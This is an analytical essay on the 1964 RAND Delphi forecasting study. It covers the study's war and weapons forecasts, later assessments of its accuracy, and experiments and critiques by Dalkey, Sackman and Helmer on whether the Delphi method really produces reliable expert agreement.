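The panel thought a major war would most likely begin through escalation. It assigned 45% to the escalation of a political crisis, 37% to the escalation of a minor war, 11% to inadvertence and 7% to a surprise attack without an obvious crisis. The members proposed 42 measures to reduce the risk. One was an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to seek peace and keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and in 1968 both signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Another, a settlement of Germany's division compatible with German membership of NATO, came about in 1990.

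When the respondents assumed that the measures they favoured would be vigorously pursued, the panel's median estimate of the risk of war fell by 75% for the 10-year period and 70% for the 25-year period. The typical member, however, cut his or her own estimate by only 25% and 33%. The results can differ this much because the median estimates before and after the change may come from different people. Gordon and Helmer wrote that appropriate policies could raise the chance of peace until 1984 to 95%, which requires the larger reduction. Cutting the risk by a third would have left the chance of peace just under 90%.

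The weapons panel suggested 58 developments and kept 32. Military secrecy limited its work, since people with access to classified projects could not reveal them and the others did not know about them. Its list included lasers as illuminators, which the US Air Force used to guide bombs from 1968. It also included incapacitating and lethal biological agents, but the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and a treaty banned them in 1972. Gordon and Helmer expected ground-launched defences against long-range missiles to be "quite effective" by 1984. The US Army opened such a site in North Dakota in 1975 but shut it down within months. Mind reading came last on the panel's list. Dolphins trained to find submarines came near the end, although, as Bauman notes, militaries were already training marine mammals in 1964.

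### Earlier reviews of the record

Gordon later reviewed the forecasts in *The Delphi Method*, a guide to the technique. He listed 13 that were "on target" and five "big misses", and called his review cursory. The misses were fusion power, general immunization, limited weather control, a world population below 6 billion in 2000 and a manned landing on Mars. He did not check dates, so his review was a version of the occurrence test.

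All 13 hits came from the science panel. That panel had 19 forecasts with a median date of 2000 or earlier, and Gordon classified 16 of them. He left out a reformed theory of physics, mining of the ocean floor and a large increase in the share of psychotic illness that doctors could treat. Even if all three counted as misses, the panel would have 13 hits out of 19, or 68%. But at least five of the hits were for things that already existed in some form in 1964: desalination, oral contraceptives, organ transplants, artificial organs and drugs that act on the mind. Gordon's paraphrases also made some forecasts easier to meet. "Reliable weather forecasts" became "more reliable", and lasers in the X-ray and gamma-ray regions became X-ray lasers. Physicists demonstrated an X-ray laser in 1984, very close to the panel's median date, but nobody has built a gamma-ray laser.

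Some of the correct forecasts were also accurate about timing. The panel's median date for a primitive form of artificial life, which could be as little as a self-replicating molecule, fell between 1986 and 1990. In 1986, the German chemist Günter von Kiedrowski reported a short piece of DNA that copied itself without enzymes.

Bauman mostly checked whether the predicted things existed in 2020, and counted artificial organs and oral contraception among the successes. For population, Bauman compared dates instead and found the panel about 80 years off. Bauman also credited a panelist with the idea of using gravity control to lift enemy troops off the ground, but Gordon and Helmer added that military use themselves. The science panel had forecast only the control of gravity, with dates ranging from 2030 to never.

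Popular lists have made the study look worse than it was. DesignTAXI's *Past Predictions For 2020 Are Nowhere Near Reality So Far* repeats a list from social media that gives 1999 as the date for a military force on the Moon. That year was the space panel's lower quartile, and the median answer was "never".

In *Asking the wrong questions*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2017) looked at the order of the automation forecasts instead of scoring them one by one. He found that the panel often expected hard problems to be solved decades before easy ones, and that it had no forecast for the internet or mobile phones. None of these tallies count such omissions as misses, because they score only the events on the panel's list.

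For comparison, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 forecasts for the year 2000 in 1967, and wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of them. Open Philanthropy reports that judges rated about 45% as having come true, though they found many too ambiguous to score easily. It also points out that such a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how surprising each forecast would have seemed to informed people at the time. Any tally of the 1964 study has the same problem, because it gives equal weight to forecasts of a pill already on sale and a working fusion reactor.

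## What experiments and later comparisons show about the method

### The flaws Gordon and Helmer listed

Gordon and Helmer criticised their own procedure at length. They thought too many people had joined or left between rounds, with more than a third of every panel answering only once. They blamed this partly on the two-month gaps between rounds, which also gave respondents time to change their minds for reasons unconnected with the survey. They thought contracts with respondents and monthly rounds would help.

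Gordon and Helmer also conceded that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous. One respondent pointed out that two people could agree on every aspect of technology and politics and still give dates at opposite ends of the range because they had read the question differently. Expertise was uneven too, because each panel's questions covered a wide field and volunteers from other panels joined in. Another respondent would have preferred one expert's opinion to several "diluted by a multitude of incompetent guessers". To remedy this, Gordon and Helmer favoured asking respondents to rate their own competence on every question.

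Some panelists objected that medians and quartile ranges hide unusual forecasts, which may turn out to be right. Gordon and Helmer replied that the method invites dissenters to give their reasons, so a panel rejects an unusual view only if its holder fails to defend it. But they admitted that they had not pressed hard enough for reasons and had dropped some items before anyone could argue about them.

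One panelist worried that a forecast might affect the event it predicted. For example, news that the economy is sound may encourage businesses and so become true, while a warning that the Russians are winning the race to the Moon may prompt a greater American effort and so prove false. Gordon and Helmer doubted that their survey would have such effects, but they showed that forecasting need not be circular even when forecasts influence events. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an event after someone announces that its probability is *x*. A forecast of *x* is consistent if *f*(*x*) = *x*.

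Suppose a warning of war makes governments more careful, so that announcing a risk of *x* makes the actual risk *f*(*x*) = 0.8 − 0.6*x*. If forecasters announce 80%, the actual risk is 32%, and if they announce 20%, it is 68%. Only a forecast of 50% is consistent, because the actual risk is then also 50%. If *f* has no sudden jumps, there is at least one consistent forecast. A self-defeating forecast has exactly one, but a self-fulfilling forecast may have several. For example, a bank might be fairly safe if forecasters announce a 10% chance of collapse and almost doomed if they announce 90%. The forecaster then helps to choose the outcome and needs more than consistency to decide which number to publish.

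Gordon and Helmer's general reply to the critics was that ambiguity, uneven expertise and bias affect traditional uses of expert judgment at least as much. This is a fair defence of their method when the alternative is a single adviser's hunch, but a weaker one when the alternative is a committee, whose members can ask what a question means before they answer it. It also does not address the dropouts, which result from sending busy people four questionnaires.

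### Experiments with questions that had answers

Gordon and Helmer called for research on self-ratings of competence, and on whether opinions converge because of argument or social pressure. In the spring and summer of 1968, Dalkey ran ten experiments at RAND with 14 groups of 11 to 30 students from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-type questions, whose answers the experimenters knew but the students did not.

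Dalkey reported in *The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion* (1969) that, more often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimate less accurate and anonymous feedback made it more accurate. Sackman disputed the comparison in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a critical review for RAND. He pointed out that the advantage of anonymous feedback over discussion was not statistically significant and that Dalkey had picked the leaders of the discussion groups at random, so a well-run committee might have done better. He also cited a 1970 experiment by Farquhar in which people estimating a complex software task did substantially better face to face.

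Part of the benefit of asking a group requires no feedback. If the true answer lies above the median, everyone who answered below the median is further from the truth than the median is. The median is therefore always at least as close to the truth as half of the group. This also holds for the 1964 panels' dates, but a median can meet that standard and still be decades out.

Almanac questions have answers that somebody already knows, so RAND also tried the method on events that had not yet happened. In May 1969, 151 students in eight groups each answered 20 of 40 questions over two rounds. The questions covered demographic, economic and political developments one to six months ahead. Dalkey and Brown could score 32 of them in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (1971). The table compares the results with those of earlier almanac experiments.

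| | Almanac questions | Short-range predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Group answer improved after feedback | 36% | 35% |
| Group answer did not change | 39% | 54% |
| Group answer became less accurate | 25% | 11% |
| Share of changed answers that improved | 60% | 76% |
| Correlation between first-round spread and error | 0.39 | 0.63 |

When feedback changed a group's prediction, it usually made it more accurate, but the improvement was small. Dalkey and Brown measured error as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the group's median to the true answer, ignoring the sign. In the groups that gave single estimates, the average error fell from 1.00 to 0.96, so a typical median was too high or too low by a factor of about 2.7 before feedback and 2.6 after it.

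Agreement grew much faster than accuracy, which Dalkey and Brown called overconvergence. On 29 of the 32 questions, the error grew relative to the spread of answers, typically by a factor of 1.8. Answers in the 1964 study also converged, with final quartile ranges only about five-eighths as wide as the first ones. If the panels' errors had also fallen by just 4%, they would still have grown by about half relative to the width of the range, and a planner who took the narrower range as a sign of better knowledge would have been misled.

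The last row of the table shows that groups that disagreed more in the first round also tended to be further from the truth. The first-round spread therefore helps readers judge how far to trust an answer, and publishing it alongside the final spread would be a partial remedy.

Neither experiment can validate a forecast thirty years ahead. In an almanac test, some members of the group may know related facts, and feedback can spread that knowledge to the others. In a six-month prediction, last month's figure is usually a good guide to the next. Neither source of accuracy helps much with a question such as when fusion power will arrive, because the answer depends on future discoveries and funding decisions. Sackman wrote that the two kinds of question have almost nothing in common except that people can hold opinions on both. Dalkey and Brown found their results reassuring, but acknowledged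 that they had tested students instead of mature experts and had not covered every difference between the laboratory and real use.

### Sackman's critique

Sackman looked at about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method against professional standards for psychological tests and questionnaires. He recommended that companies and governments stop using it until researchers had established its principles experimentally. He also suggested, without claiming to prove it, that most Delphi results were probably unreliable.

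He thought most items were too vague for the answers to mean much. A one-line description of a future event leaves each respondent to imagine a different version of it, and he compared such items to inkblots. He used the 1964 study's list of automation forecasts as an example, and the difficulty of scoring items such as "reliable weather forecasts" supports his view. He also doubted that respondents thought very hard. He timed himself during a Bell Canada Delphi study and answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each.

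Sackman also questioned whether experts were needed. Over several years, he asked classes of about a dozen graduate students to put the 1964 study's automation and science items in the order they expected them to happen. The typical student's ranking correlated at about 0.70 with the panel's, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. He admitted that the exercise was informal. The students answered at least six years after the panel, and he had not put the items in random order, which may have given them clues. The exercise also tested only the order of events, so a student who dated every event twenty years later than the panel did could still have matched its order perfectly.

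Better-controlled comparisons also found that expertise made little difference. For a Bell Canada study of home communications, Bedford (1972) put the same questions to 25 housewives and 26 experts and found very few differences. Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick (1950) asked 26 people about 152 social and technological events. The better-informed half got 56% of their short-term predictions right and the other half got 50%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. These studies suggest that an expert's advantage is modest when a question depends on politics, markets and public taste. They are weaker evidence about narrowly technical items, such as whether doctors could modify a particular gene, because a layman may not understand the question.

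Sackman's most serious charge was that Delphi produces agreement through suggestion. In the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people a fixed point of light in a dark room, where it appears to move, and asked them how far it had moved. People who heard one another's estimates soon settled on a common figure. Sackman noted that Delphi panels converge about as quickly, typically within three or four rounds. Dalkey had also found that showing people the group's median produced as much agreement as showing them both the median and reasons.

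The RAND experiments support a milder version of this charge. The group's answer moved towards the truth more often than away from it, which we would not expect if feedback only made people conform. But the movement was slight and the convergence large, so conformity probably accounts for much of the agreement. The 1964 data cannot settle the matter. The median would not change if everyone simply moved closer to it, so the large shifts in some of the panels' medians must have had another cause, whether persuasion, new wording or new respondents.

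### Helmer's defence

Three years later, Helmer (1977) defended long-range forecasting in *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, published at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. He was responding to a wider disenchantment with forecasters, who had failed to foresee events such as the oil embargo of 1973, and did not mention Sackman.

Helmer argued that critics were wrong to judge a forecast by how much uncertainty it leaves. Planners can avoid some uncertainty by asking people who have the information they lack, but some is unavoidable because nobody has the information yet. A good forecast removes the avoidable uncertainty and makes the rest plain. A tree grower, for example, must guess the demand for timber and newsprint decades ahead. Even a forecast that gives only probabilities helps, because it prompts the grower to prepare for more than one outcome.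 A slight improvement in average planning results may be enough to justify the cost of a survey.

This answers the complaint that long-range forecasts are inaccurate, but not Sackman's main objection. To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, a method has to represent the unavoidable part accurately. Overconvergence understates that part by narrowing the range of opinion without a matching gain in knowledge. A planner who sees a panel's range shrink from 40 years to 16 cannot tell how much of the change comes from better information and how much from a wish to agree.

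Helmer proposed a remedy for another weakness of the 1964 study, which had asked about each event separately. In cross-impact analysis, experts also estimate how each event would change the probability of every other. Such links matter for the space forecasts. Suppose a panel gives a lunar base and a Mars landing a 50% chance each. If the two are independent, there is a 25% chance that neither happens. If both depend entirely on the same budget decision, that chance is 50%. A list of separate dates doesn't show the risk that a single vote in Congress will make most of the forecasts wrong. But the estimated links between events usually rest on intuition as much as the forecasts do, and Helmer called the method a substitute for a proper theory.

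### Checks on Delphi forecasts

Helmer also cited some evidence that Delphi forecasts could be accurate. In 1970, Robert Ament published a comparison of the 1964 study with a repeat carried out in 1969. He worked with the Institute for the Future, a research group that Gordon and Helmer had helped to found. According to Helmer, the institute found that about 60% of events had happened by the time of the check if Delphi respondents had given them a 60% chance of doing so.

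Forecasters who achieve this at every level of probability are called well calibrated, and a planner can use their figures much as an insurer uses accident rates. The 1964 study was in the sample, which makes this the most direct early test of its probabilities. But a check made around 1970 could cover only events the panels had expected within about five years, and many of those were space missions already scheduled. Helmer also did not say how many events were checked. If there were only 20, each with a 60% chance, anything from 10 to 14 successes would be unsurprising, so a forecaster whose true success rate was 50% or 70% could easily have got the same result. Ament was not an outsider either, since the Institute for the Future's publications list includes a report on technological forecasts by Gordon and Ament.

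Sackman also criticised a planned comparison in which pooled opinion had supplied the forecasts and would also decide which events had happened. This matters most for vague items, because generous judges can always find something that fits.

In another test of the method, a 1969 study by McLoughlin, two groups of experts separately forecast the same 55 items. For events expected before 1990, the differences between the two groups' median dates had a standard deviation of about 3.5 years. The forecasting specialist Joseph Martino considered this highly consistent. Sackman replied that it left each forecast uncertain by about seven years either way, which is a lot for an event expected within the next twenty years.

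Sackman's figure is somewhat too high. The difference between two medians includes random error from both, so if the panels were equally noisy, each median had a standard deviation of about 2.5 years and a margin of about five years either way. That is fairly good agreement for such questions. But two panels can agree because they share a mistaken assumption. Two panels of space engineers in 1963, for example, would probably have made the same mistake about NASA's budget. Gordon later wrote that one panel's results do not predict another panel's answers.

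Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), published in the same year as Helmer's defence, was less favourable. Kreling asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions in the light of what had happened since. The forecasts appeared over-optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Kreling did not assess the 1964 study, and relied on the forecasters to judge their own predictions. But people usually judge their own past forecasts kindly, so their disappointment carries some weight.

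### Records of other technology forecasts

Judges rated about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts for 2000 as accurate, but those forecasts did not come from a Delphi survey and included none of the 1964 study's results. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains how Richard Albright scored them in 2002. Eight judges with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (a bafflingly bad idea). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. The judges gave their best marks to cheap, high-capacity communications and the pervasive use of computers in business, and their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

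Muehlhauser's review is most useful for what it shows about Kahn and Wiener's confidence. They listed 25 "less likely" developments and described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between about 17% (odds of one to five) and 83% (five to one). Since the main 100 were supposed to be likelier than these, Muehlhauser inferred that Kahn and Wiener gave each of them a chance above 83%. If so, they were right about half as often as they expected. Gordon and Helmer's request for 50% and 90% dates was better, because it lets readers check the forecasters' confidence without having to infer it from remarks about betting.

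In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) tested whether the accuracy of many technology forecasts depended on the forecasting method or on eight other attributes. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. But forecasts from experts had the highest number of events that happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

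Their results describe technology forecasts in general and don't score the 1964 study itself, but the study shows the same pattern, with more of its forecasts right about whether something would happen than about when. Some of the difference between methods may come from the questions each is used to answer. Quantitative methods need a series of past measurements, which exist for things like aircraft speeds or component prices. People tend to turn to experts when there is no such series, as with artificial life or a base on Mars, and the dates of those developments would be hard to predict by any method.

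Two other findings fit the 1964 study less well. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect events too late as too early, whereas the 1964 panels' clearest failures, such as fusion power and the Mars landing, were nearly all too early. They also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not explain why from their data, but the automation panel's dates for translation and household robots were wrong by decades.

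### How later writers have used the study

The study did more for the method's popularity than any of RAND's experiments. Dalkey wrote in 1969 that its publication had given Delphi "a very large boost" and had coincided with a surge of interest in long-range forecasting. Companies soon used the method to forecast technology, and other organisations applied it to education, transport and public health. Gordon later said that the study and RAND's wider interest in forecasting had made futures research respectable. Sackman used the study as a standard example of what was wrong with Delphi. Later reviewers such as Bauman have mostly gone back to it for its predictions.

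Much of the method's later use has had little to do with predicting dates. In September 2008, Gordon searched a database of research literature and found 105 publications on Delphi studies, with health sciences by far the largest field. In one of his examples, 28 experts from 12 countries used the method to agree on standard definitions of low back pain, so that researchers could compare how common it was in different places. Overconvergence is a less serious fault in such a study than in a forecast of fusion power, because a shared definition is useful even if some experts accepted it mainly to reach agreement.
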